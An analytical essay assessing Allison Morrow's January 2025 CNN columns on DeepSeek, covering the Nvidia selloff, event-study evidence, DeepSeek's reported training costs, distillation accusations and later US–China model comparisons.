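# Allison Morrow on DeepSeek and the January 2025 Nvidia selloff

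## What Morrow wrote in the week of the selloff

On Monday 27 January 2025, the American chip maker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in one day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that said it had built an AI model to rival the best American ones for a few million dollars. The next day, Allison Morrow (2025), who writes about business for CNN, argued in *DeepSeek just blew up the AI industry's narrative that it needs more* that DeepSeek had undercut the industry's case for ever more money and electricity. Two days later, in *OpenAI now wants to make DeepSeek look like the villain*, Morrow mocked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for complaining that DeepSeek had copied its models. CNN labelled both pieces "Analysis". Both contain enough jokes that readers have to work a little to tell which statements are meant seriously.

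The events behind them took about a month. DeepSeek, which the Hangzhou investment firm High-Flyer backs, released V3 on 26 December 2024 (Liu, Qu and Jia, 2025, *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI*). V3 is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. R1 followed on 20 January (Olson, 2025, *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley*). It is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

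The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for private companies to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. The technology newsletter Disconnect described the scene as typical of an industry ready to sacrifice almost anything to build bigger models. By the following Monday DeepSeek's app ranked first in Apple's app store, and the selloff happened that day.

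The dispute in January 2025 was about whether better models must take more compute, and therefore more capital spending, much of which becomes Nvidia's revenue. Compute is the computing work of training and running a model, most of it done on specialized chips of the kind Nvidia sells. Capital spending is money a company puts into lasting assets such as data centers and chips. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data, before anyone uses the model. A base model is the general model that developers make first and then train into more specialized ones; V3 is the base model of R1.

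### The argument of 28 January

Morrow opens with a mock history of AI in the 2020s. In it, technology companies ask for money, ask again, and then chant for more power, while Wall Street asks where its return is. "Power" means electricity, and one joke is about restarting Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

The industry did hold the view Morrow was mocking. Axios' *DeepSeek erodes AI industry's "size is everything" faith* (2025) traced it to the two years since ChatGPT, when American firms shared a belief that more chips, money, power and data would keep making AI better. Altman had written in an essay the year before that machine learning gets "predictably better with scale". In Morrow's version, the industry, by its own reasoning, had to keep increasing compute, so it had to buy Nvidia's best chips by the tens of thousands and build giant data centers. Morrow adds that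 the companies' leaders had called all this crucial to their projects, and that American leadership in AI was supposed to depend on it.

Morrow contrasts that with DeepSeek's claim that it built its base model for less than $6 million, using 2,000 Nvidia chips. Altman had put the cost of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, at more than $100 million, and Morrow says it used 25,000 of the more powerful H100 chips. On these figures, DeepSeek needed about a seventeenth of the money and a twelfth of the chips. Morrow attributes the $6 million to the base model, V3, rather than to R1, the model getting the attention. Olson, writing the same day, gives it as the cost of the computing power behind R1.

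Morrow is less careful about the chips. She writes that DeepSeek obtained its 2,000 chips before the US restricted exports to China, and later calls them "a handful of old processors". Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, distinguished two sets of chips. DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from before the restrictions, but said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under those restrictions. The H800 is the same generation as the H100, with slower links between chips, so "old" is wrong. The error makes the news look worse for Nvidia than it was, because a ChatGPT rival trained on obsolete hardware would have been worse for the company than one that needed 2,000 nearly current Nvidia chips.

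Morrow concludes from the numbers that the money and computing power Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had called crucial "may end up being wildly overblown". Stargate was six days old when the market fell, which Morrow calls awkward timing for the Trump administration. If DeepSeek could manage with so few chips, Morrow writes, "maybe Nvidia's tech customers soon won't need as many as they'd thought". Nvidia had grown into a $3 trillion company within a couple of years because demand for its chips looked boundless, so its value could fall sharply before it lost any orders.

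This reasoning has a gap. Altman's claim was that more compute makes a better model. DeepSeek's result, if DeepSeek described it accurately, was that a model of a given quality takes less compute than people had thought. Both can be true. If so, a company with DeepSeek's methods and fifty times its chips should build an even better model. Altman said roughly this in a public reply to R1 that week, calling it an impressive model for the price and adding that more compute was "more important now than ever". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the position is consistent. To get from "cheaper" to "overblown", Morrow needs a further premise, either that buyers would not want much more AI at the lower price or that the extra quality would not be worth its cost. The column never states one, and the nearest thing to it comes from an analyst.

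### Morrow, Luria and Wedbush

The column's strongest economic claims come from Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment group D.A. Davidson. He told Morrow that the scaling up of data centers, on its current course, was "highly unlikely to be economic to Nvidia's customers". On this view, the chips may do everything Nvidia promises and still not earn back what they cost.

Morrow then divides the industry's work in two, apparently following Luria. One part is designing models with better algorithms and sounder reasoning, which takes "finesse, as opposed to brute force". Luria thought this work "valid and important". The other is the Stargate path of giant energy investments, which Luria thought looked "ridiculous". Luria said DeepSeek had made it clear that spending on that scale would be "at the very least, wasteful".

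The prediction that the data centers would not pay off was Luria's. Morrow did not make it in her own words, but she gave Luria most of the space and raised no objection.

Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush objected, and Morrow gives them the last word. In a letter to clients, they wrote that Nvidia was the only chip company launching "autonomous, robotics, and broader AI use cases", and that a competitive chatbot for consumers was a far smaller thing than broader AI infrastructure. This doesn't fully answer Luria, who doubted that Nvidia's customers would earn a return. Wedbush replied, in effect, that those customers had no other supplier. Both could be right. Morrow introduces the letter by remarking that Wall Street is prone to tantrums, which is sensible, but it also weakens the selloff as evidence for anything in the column.

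Morrow hedges most of the article's claims, though the hedges are easy to miss among the jokes. Morrow writes that DeepSeek "claims" its cost and chip count, and that it will "potentially break the spell" that kept investors paying. The spending "may" turn out to be overblown, and customers will "maybe" need fewer chips "if DeepSeek really did" what it said. Morrow also writes that one bad day on the market is no apocalypse and that AI "isn't dead". Almost the only factual statement Morrow doesn't hedge is that DeepSeek's model is basically a cheaper and more efficient ChatGPT, which DeepSeek built on a fraction of OpenAI's budget.

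The headline has none of this caution. In it, DeepSeek "just blew up" the industry's narrative, as though the matter were settled. Whoever wrote it took the verb from Morrow's opening, where DeepSeek arrives "to blow up the industry's whole narrative", but left out the qualifications. A reader who stops at the headline will think that the industry did not need the money. Morrow instead argues in the text that the industry's case for needing it had become doubtful, which is much easier to defend.

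Morrow writes surprisingly little about the American lead over China. She mentions it twice, both times as something other people had tied to spending, first the companies' leaders and then the Trump administration with its half-trillion-dollar announcement ("Oops!"). She does not discuss how far Chinese models had caught up or whether they would stay level, and she gives the export restrictions half a sentence. The most one can conclude from the column is that outspending everybody does not by itself secure a lead.

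Kahn quoted Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who argued that by limiting China's access to chips the US had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". He countered with Miles Brundage, an AI policy expert who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage argued that compute has many uses beyond one training run, such as running more experiments or having a model attempt the same problem many times, and that American companies had more chips for these uses. If he is right, DeepSeek's efficiency narrows the American advantage but doesn't remove it.

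### The column of 30 January

By midweek, discussion had moved from DeepSeek's spending to how it had achieved its results. On Tuesday, Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and its biggest investor, Microsoft, were looking into whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's intellectual property in breach of OpenAI's terms of service. On Wednesday, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that the company was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

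Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* includes an explanation by David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had just become the White House's "AI czar". He described a student model querying a parent model, millions of times if necessary, and learning to mimic its reasoning. Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI. OpenAI made a weaker claim, citing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have" done so.

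Morrow responded that OpenAI was being hypocritical. It had built its business on data scraped from the internet without permission, and now it was accusing another startup of "more or less the same thing". The New York Times and others were suing OpenAI for training its models on their copyrighted work. OpenAI did not deny using the material but argued that this was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Morrow thought the headline at 404 Media might be the best summary of the irony. According to the article, OpenAI had in some cases broken the terms of service of those it took data from, which is what it suspected DeepSeek of doing.

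Two of the people Morrow quotes were untroubled by the possibility that DeepSeek had used distillation. Lutz Finger, a senior visiting lecturer at Cornell, said he would be surprised if it had not, and equally surprised if anyone ever proved it, because distillation is easy to do and, with some skill, easy to disguise. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that the core algorithm behind everyone's models came from Google's DeepMind lab, and that most breakthroughs in the field are "borrowed".

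Morrow also offers "the more generous read", in which OpenAI, as the best-known American AI company, was trying to establish some rules in an industry that had hardly any and that few outsiders understood. Zack Kass, a consultant who once led OpenAI's go-to-market work, gives this reading some support. He told Morrow that distillation is common, but that one organization typically owns both models. Querying ChatGPT on a large scale to train a rival model would raise "legitimate concerns" about unauthorized use of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software reaches its models. Kass did not say that DeepSeek had done this.

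The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't establish what DeepSeek did, which matters a good deal to the first column. If DeepSeek's engineers trained on ChatGPT's answers, part of their model's quality came from OpenAI's expensive training, and $6 million was the price of following a company that had already paid much more. 404 Media noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Sacks were using this practice, called distillation, to explain how DeepSeek had done so well for so little. Morrow puts the complaint down to "a bit of a sour grapes moment" and never considers how it would affect the argument about cost, which is the largest omission in the two columns.

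### Olson and Kahn on the same days

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, reached a similar view to Morrow's. OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion in a single round and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, which now looked to Olson like "a giant waste". But she wrote that the money was "not exactly" for nothing, because the winners would need both raw computing power and the efficiencies that Chinese firms had worked out under the chip restrictions. Her verdict is milder than Luria's on Stargate, since she still sees a use for large data centers.

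Olson was also more definite than Morrow about who stood to lose. Olson's column begins with the head of an AI company who was asked at a private dinner what protected the business from competitors, and answered that nobody else had raised as many billions. That was poor protection against DeepSeek, which charged businesses 55 cents per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), compared with $15 at OpenAI. A price gap like that hurts companies that sell access to models, but it doesn't necessarily hurt the company that sells them chips. Morrow, who is arguing against a single narrative, doesn't distinguish between the two.

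Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, wrote on the evening of the selloff that predictions of Nvidia's doom might be premature. His main reason was the rebound effect, also called the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that the total rises. High running costs had kept many businesses from finding profitable uses for AI, and cheap models could change that. His other reason was that R1 is a reasoning model. Such a model gives better answers the more computing it does while answering, and customers who want those answers in seconds still need advanced chips.

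Kahn saw a different danger for Nvidia. Rivals such as AMD and Groq might take some of its business in chips for running models, where its lead was smaller than in chips for training them. Even so, a smaller share of a much bigger market could leave Nvidia with higher revenue. Kahn was as cautious as Morrow had been in making the opposite case, using "may" and "could" throughout. They differ on a premise that Morrow left out, about what buyers do when AI gets cheaper.

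### What can be tested

Once the jokes and the borrowed opinions are out of the way, the first column rests on four claims that evidence can bear on.

1. Investors had reason to doubt the demand for Nvidia's chips. Morrow says so on the condition that DeepSeek's account was true. Share prices can show what investors believed; only Nvidia's later sales can show whether they were right.
2. The model was cheap. Morrow gives the figures as DeepSeek's own but builds on them, and the complaint about distillation bears on this claim as much as the accounts do.
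3. The American lead did not follow from spending. Morrow implies this more than argues it. It would take a record of how Chinese and American models compared over time, and of what each side had spent.
4. The planned spending was excessive. Morrow says it may have been, Luria that it was. This is the hardest of the four to settle, because companies can go on building for years and still turn out to have built too much.

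## What the share prices showed

Morrow treated the selloff as a sign that investors had begun to doubt that AI would need as many chips and as much electricity as they had expected. The closing prices on 27 January 2025 support that reading, even though they cover only one day, because the heaviest losses fell on companies that sell chips or electricity.

### The closing prices of 27 January

Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 17% of its market value. This was a record in dollars at the time, but not in percent. Vistra, an independent power producer, lost 28.3% the same day, the largest fall in the S&P 500 according to the Inquirer's *How Chinese AI company DeepSeek shook up US markets, by the numbers* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock crash* (2026) used the words "record wipeout" for a later Nvidia slide, in November 2026.

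The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 1.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq down 3%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose slightly. Most companies in the S&P 500 rose, 351 of them by the Inquirer's count. The asset manager State Street Global Advisors wrote in *DeepSeek's game changing implications for the AI play* that the index had never before fallen so much on a day when more than 300 of its stocks rose. Axios pointed out in *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world* that each index lost roughly in proportion to Nvidia's weight in it.

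Most of the closing changes below come from Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025). The Amazon figure comes from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and the Oracle figure comes from the property news site Bisnow.

| Company | Change on 27 January | Place in the AI business |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | −28.3% | sells electricity |
| GE Vernova | −21.5% | makes power equipment |
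| Constellation Energy | −20.8% | sells electricity |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | sells AI chips |
| Oracle | about −14% | Stargate partner, rents out computing |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | buys chips, sells models and computing |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | buys chips, sells computing |
| Amazon | +0.2% | buys chips, sells computing |
| Meta | +1.9% | buys chips, gives its models away |
| Apple | +3.3% | puts AI into phones |

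Other chip companies' shares fell about as much as Nvidia's. By mid-afternoon, Broadcom was down more than 19% and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, was down more than 15%, according to McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*.

### Doubt about compute or doubt about AI

Investors were selective in what they sold that Monday. If they had lost faith in AI, they would have sold everything connected with it. Hansen and Alpert compared several funds and found that the three largest AI funds lost between 2.7% and 4.3%, while a fund of chipmakers lost 9.8% and a fund of uranium and nuclear companies lost 11.1%.

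Investors sold the electricity companies whose shares had soared on hopes of supplying data centers, while Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power all rose. Construction Dive quoted analysts at the investment bank Jefferies as saying that the optimistic case for independent power producers depended entirely on data centers. PGIM's *DeepSeek Triggers AI Selloff* (2025) noted that natural gas futures fell too, which would be hard to explain if the worry had been about chatbots.

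Axios concluded that cheap AI is bad for companies that sell it or supply what goes into it, and good for the far more numerous companies that buy it. Some of the share prices fit that conclusion less clearly. Apple gained more than $100 billion in value, which could be because it stood to benefit as a buyer. But Molla, in *Maybe Apple isn't an AI company after all*, suggested that Apple had done so badly at AI that investors no longer counted it as an AI stock, so they may have bought its shares just to have somewhere to put their money. Palantir was down 7% by mid-afternoon, even though it sells AI software and should benefit from cheaper models.

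Palantir had also been the best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024, with Vistra second and Constellation tenth. Nervous investors selling whatever had gone up most may therefore explain part of the table. But that doesn't explain why Apple and Meta rose, since both belong to the group of seven technology giants that had driven most of the market's gains over two years.

A later release helps to separate the effect of a low price from the effect of Chinese competition. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another model close to the best American ones. K3 completed a standard set of tests for only 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1 had undercut OpenAI by a wide margin. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how markets reacted to the two releases. Both times, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 fell about 3%. But Nvidia fell only 4.6%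 in July 2026, and rival Chinese AI companies lost the most, including Zhipu AI, which fell 35.1%.

This is good support for Morrow's reading, since the model that set off the Nvidia selloff was the one said to be extremely cheap, but it isn't proof. Taboga warns that the July prices also reflected a wider fall in chip shares and an escalation of the war between the US and Iran.

### Why that Monday

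By 27 January the $6 million figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. If share prices reflect public information as quickly as textbooks suggest, Nvidia's should have fallen earlier.

Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for download figures and outside analyses to circulate. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store on Sunday 26 January, and US Google searches for the company peaked two days later. Investors may have needed R1 to convince them that a cheap base model could lead to a model as good as OpenAI's best. If so, they were responding, a little late, to real news about costs. Some probably sold because others were selling, and the closing price can't distinguish them from those who sold because of the news.

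Several big technology companies were also due to report earnings that week, and Deutsche Bank thought nervousness about those reports had contributed to the selloff. The Stargate announcement had lifted Oracle and Microsoft days before, so part of their fall on Monday reversed that gain. Investors also bought government bonds, as they tend to do when they are generally fearful, and this pushed the yield on ten-year US Treasuries down by 0.08 percentage points, according to UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns*.

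### What event studies add

An event study tries to remove the part of a share's movement that would have happened without the event. The researcher uses past data to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, predicts its return during the event, and subtracts that prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. For example, if a share normally moves twice as much as the market, the model predicts a 3% drop on a day when the market drops 1.5%. If the share actually drops 17%, its abnormal return is −14%.

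Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, comes closest to a proper study of the episode. Zhao sorted American listed companies by how often generative AI came up on their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, treating those that mentioned it often as likely users of AI. Companies that supply AI models or hardware were left out. Zhao then added up each company's abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. These are the differences between its actual returns and those predicted from the whole market's movement and the usual gaps in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

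The 733 likely users did about 1.2% better than the other companies, a gain Zhao estimates at roughly $200 billion in total. AI providers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, had an abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao found no similar gap between users and others in the six trading days before R1's release, or when sorting companies by their talk of tariffs instead of AI. The users' advantage didn't reverse over the following month.

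Like the table, these results show gains for buyers and losses for sellers. They are less useful as a measurement of 27 January. The window opens on the day of the Stargate announcement and closes with Tuesday's rebound, so the −4.6% mixes the shock with good news before and after it. All 733 companies were also measured over the same six days, so they amount to far fewer than 733 separate tests. Zhao labels the draft preliminary.

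Other research is less helpful. Taboga reports raw price changes without a statistical model, and says they can't serve even as an upper limit on DeepSeek's effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) averages over 29 model releases, so it reveals little about the Monday of the selloff. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, found a significant negative reaction in American chip shares, which was already clear from the closing prices.

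DeepSeek probably caused most of Nvidia's 17% fall, though there is no sound estimate of how much. Nervousness about earnings is a poor explanation for a fall eleven times as large as the market's.

### Tuesday's rebound

A 17% loss worth $589 billion implies that Nvidia began Monday at about $3.46 trillion (589 divided by 0.17) and ended it at about $2.88 trillion. Hoskins and Edwards report in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock* that the shares rose 8.8% on Tuesday. That gain was worth about $253 billion, or 43% of what Nvidia had lost. It was less than half of the loss, even though 8.8 is more than half of 17, because the gain applies to the smaller base of $2.88 trillion. A full recovery would have taken a rise of more than 20%.

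After two days, Nvidia was still worth almost 10% less than on the Friday before, so CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, was wrong to tell its readers that the company had recovered "the bulk" of the drop. In the same two days, the S&P 500 had regained about 60% of its own loss and the Nasdaq about two-thirds, so the doubt that remained after the panic was mostly about Nvidia.

That doubt was limited. Even at Monday's close, investors valued Nvidia at nearly $3 trillion, a price that made sense only if they expected customers to keep buying enormous numbers of chips. They had become less sure of the industry's story but had not abandoned it, which is roughly what Morrow describes in her hedged sentences.

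### Whether the fall was overdone

Many analysts immediately thought the selloff was excessive. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, quoted a Jefferies note from that Monday that called the reaction "largely overdone". Analysts at Mizuho and Raymond James expected the rebound effect that Kahn had described. Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird strongly suspected that DeepSeek would not disrupt existing AI models at all.

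Brian Colello, a strategist at the research firm Morningstar, kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share because he doubted that the big buyers of chips would pause their plans. Bloomingbit's *Should have bought during the crash* reported that Nvidia closed on Tuesday at $128.86, which puts Monday's close near $118 and the previous Friday's near $143. By his estimate, the shares were about 10% too expensive before DeepSeek and about 9% too cheap after it. So even an analyst who expected no change in demand could regard about half of the fall as a correction.

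A year later, the optimists looked right. In a January 2026 Bloomberg article, *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, Reinicke reported that Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the selloff. That gain is measured from Monday's low close; measured from the Friday before, it was about 31%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the selloff a "massive overreaction".

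The recovery doesn't show that investors were unreasonable. A share price reflects several possible futures, weighted by how likely investors think each is. Suppose that on the Friday investors had felt certain of strong demand for chips, and that weak demand would have halved Nvidia's value. A 17% fall then means that by Monday evening they saw about a one-in-three chance of weak demand, since a third of 50% is roughly 17%. They would still have seen a two-in-three chance of strong demand and a recovery in the shares. To show that they were unreasonable, one would have to show that one in three was too high given what anybody knew in January 2025, and the price in January 2026 provides very little evidence of that.

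The share price has also become harder for the optimists to use as evidence. Nvidia's shares reached a 52-week high of $243.37, then closed at $178.67 on 9 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). One fall early that month, of 9.26%, was the largest in a day since the DeepSeek selloff, according to Sen's *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (2026). The shares dropped another 7.8% on Friday 4 December and traded at around $131.40 early on Monday 7 December, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026). Those figures imply that Friday's close was near $139, below the price before most investors had heard of DeepSeek.

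Nvidia's shares lost 26% in November up to the 28th, soon after the company had reported quarterly revenue 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). The fall is no better proof that the doubters were right than the price in January 2026 was that they were wrong. Worries about AI spending contributed to it, but so did a delayed quarterly filing, weaknesses in Nvidia's internal financial controls and scrutiny of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

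## What the records show about DeepSeek's costs and the US lead

Morrow's figure of less than $6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published along with the model. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Its cluster had 2,048 of the chips, so each ran for about 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

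R1 added very little to the cost. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025 but published one that September, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that also appeared in the journal Nature. The table puts the two costs together, both calculated at $2 an hour. R1-Zero was a first version of R1 that DeepSeek trained entirely by trial and error.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
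| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final polishing | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

CTV News reported the $294,000 as much lower than the figures for American rivals, but this compares the last 5% of DeepSeek's costs with a rival's entire cost. R1 could not exist without V3's base model, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly added the roughly $6 million cost of that model. The two costs total about $5.9 million, so it hardly matters that Morrow attributed the $6 million to the base model and Olson attributed it to R1.

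### Whether to believe the figure

The count of hours is plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (an internal number that training sets). V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", so each token uses only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish them in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion a second, which is around a third of an H800's rated speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and about what well-run clusters achieve.

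*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate V3's training time at about 2.5 million hours, again close to what DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can't audit the reported hours, but a total that size doesn't require a secret stock of chips.

DeepSeek disclosed that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", which are tests of how much each part of a design contributes. The figure is GPU hours multiplied by a rental rate, so it also leaves out salaries and counts rent instead of the price of the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, 2,048 of them would have cost $61 million, eleven times DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek reported that it never had to repeat part of the run, but it did not say how many earlier attempts had failed.

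DeepSeek refined V3 with help from an early model of the R1 type, and the 5,000 hours it lists for that stage can hardly include the time spent training that earlier model.

At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated the rest. It believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and calculated that the servers would cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to run. Both figures depend on the firm's own estimate of the chip count.

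The $5.6 million covers one successful training run, while the $1.6 billion is closer to the cost of a laboratory that can attempt one. The larger figure is the fairer comparison with Stargate's $500 billion, and it is only 0.3% as much. Morrow's contrast still holds with that figure, but it doesn't mean that anybody with $6 million could have built V3.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek, argued that same week that V3's cost was not unusual. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He thought V3 could have cost an eighth as much as American models from a year before and still fit the trend, since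 it was somewhat worse. Amodei had an obvious interest in playing down a rival, and he was also arguing for tighter export controls. He gave no exact cost for Sonnet.

But if his trend is even roughly right, Morrow's comparison is much less surprising. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 28 months before DeepSeek released V3. If costs fell fourfold each year, a model that cost $100 million to train in August 2022 would have cost about $4 million by December 2024. V3 is better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek may well have beaten the trend, but by far less than the factor of 17 that Morrow's figures suggest.

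The $100 million may not cover the same items, either. When Altman was asked at a 2023 event whether training GPT-4 had cost that much, he said it had cost more but didn't say which expenses he was counting.

Morrow's chip comparison is worse. Morrow writes that "OpenAI says" it used 25,000 H100s for GPT-4, but OpenAI explicitly withheld the hardware details in its technical report on the model. The first H100 systems also went on sale in October 2022, two months after the training ended. Outside estimates of about 25,000 chips refer to the older A100. If those are right, DeepSeek trained V3 on newer processors than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, the opposite of what "a handful of old processors" implies. Morrow's remark that DeepSeek got its chips before the export restrictions is more defensible than it looks, since the US did not extend the restrictions to the H800 until October 2023.

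Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison. Meta released it in July 2024 and published its training time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Llama's 30.84 million H100 hours with V3's 2.788 million H800 hours and concludes that Llama performed no better than V3. Within half a year of Llama's release, V3 had been trained with about one-eleventh as many GPU hours, on chips with slower links.

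Most of the difference probably came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama puts every token through all 405 billion of its parameters, eleven times as many as V3 uses for each token, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek refined this design but did not invent it, and American companies could use it too. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a smaller mixture-of-experts model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

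So the model really was cheap to train, by a factor of about ten against its closest published American counterpart.

### Distillation

When Morrow mocked OpenAI's complaint on 30 January, the company had offered only "indications" that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. Later accusations were much more specific. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. The State Department accused the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

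The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the most direct charge in a joint security advisory that September. They said that DeepSeek had run organized campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1, targeting reasoning in particular. They also said that six Chinese companies had together extracted billions of tokens from American models, which made training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models.

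All of these accusers have a stake in the answer, and the size of distillation's effect remains unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Measuring its effect on V3 and R1 would require training them again without the disputed data, which only DeepSeek could do.

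A few billion tokens would be a tiny addition to the 14.8 trillion in V3's main training, but in the later stages of training, a small amount of good data can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek showed this when it trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, which made them much better at reasoning.

DeepSeek denies deliberately copying OpenAI. It wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek added in a statement released with the Nature paper that R1's success did not depend on the output of rivals' models.

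The best evidence on DeepSeek's side is R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the base model problems with known answers and rewarded correct solutions, without supplying worked examples. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This kind of training doesn't require answers from a rival, although DeepSeek itself says the base model had already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning from the web.

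DeepSeek probably did distill American models to some extent. Distillation is much less likely to explain V3's low cost, because the elevenfold saving over Llama comes mainly from passing each token through fewer parameters, and copied answers don't change that number. Copied answers could have made the model better for the same money.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, matters more for the American lead than for DeepSeek's costs. It lets a company catch up cheaply, though leading may still be expensive, and a follower that relies on a rival's answers has nothing to copy once it has caught up. But a leader whose head start lasts only a few months may not have time to earn back what it spent.

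The US government has promised to stop the practice. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures by September.

### How far behind DeepSeek is

In January 2025 the US lead looked small. In DeepSeek's own comparison, its R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, against 75.7% for o1, OpenAI's best public reasoning model. R1 was slightly ahead on one programming test, 65.9% to 63.4%, but far behind on short factual questions, 30.1% to 47.0%. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1.

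The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has since tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a 2025 summary of the first round, reported that they trailed American models in cost, performance, security and adoption.

CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, based on which models had solved which tasks, and then compared when American and Chinese models had reached each level of ability. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the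 time.

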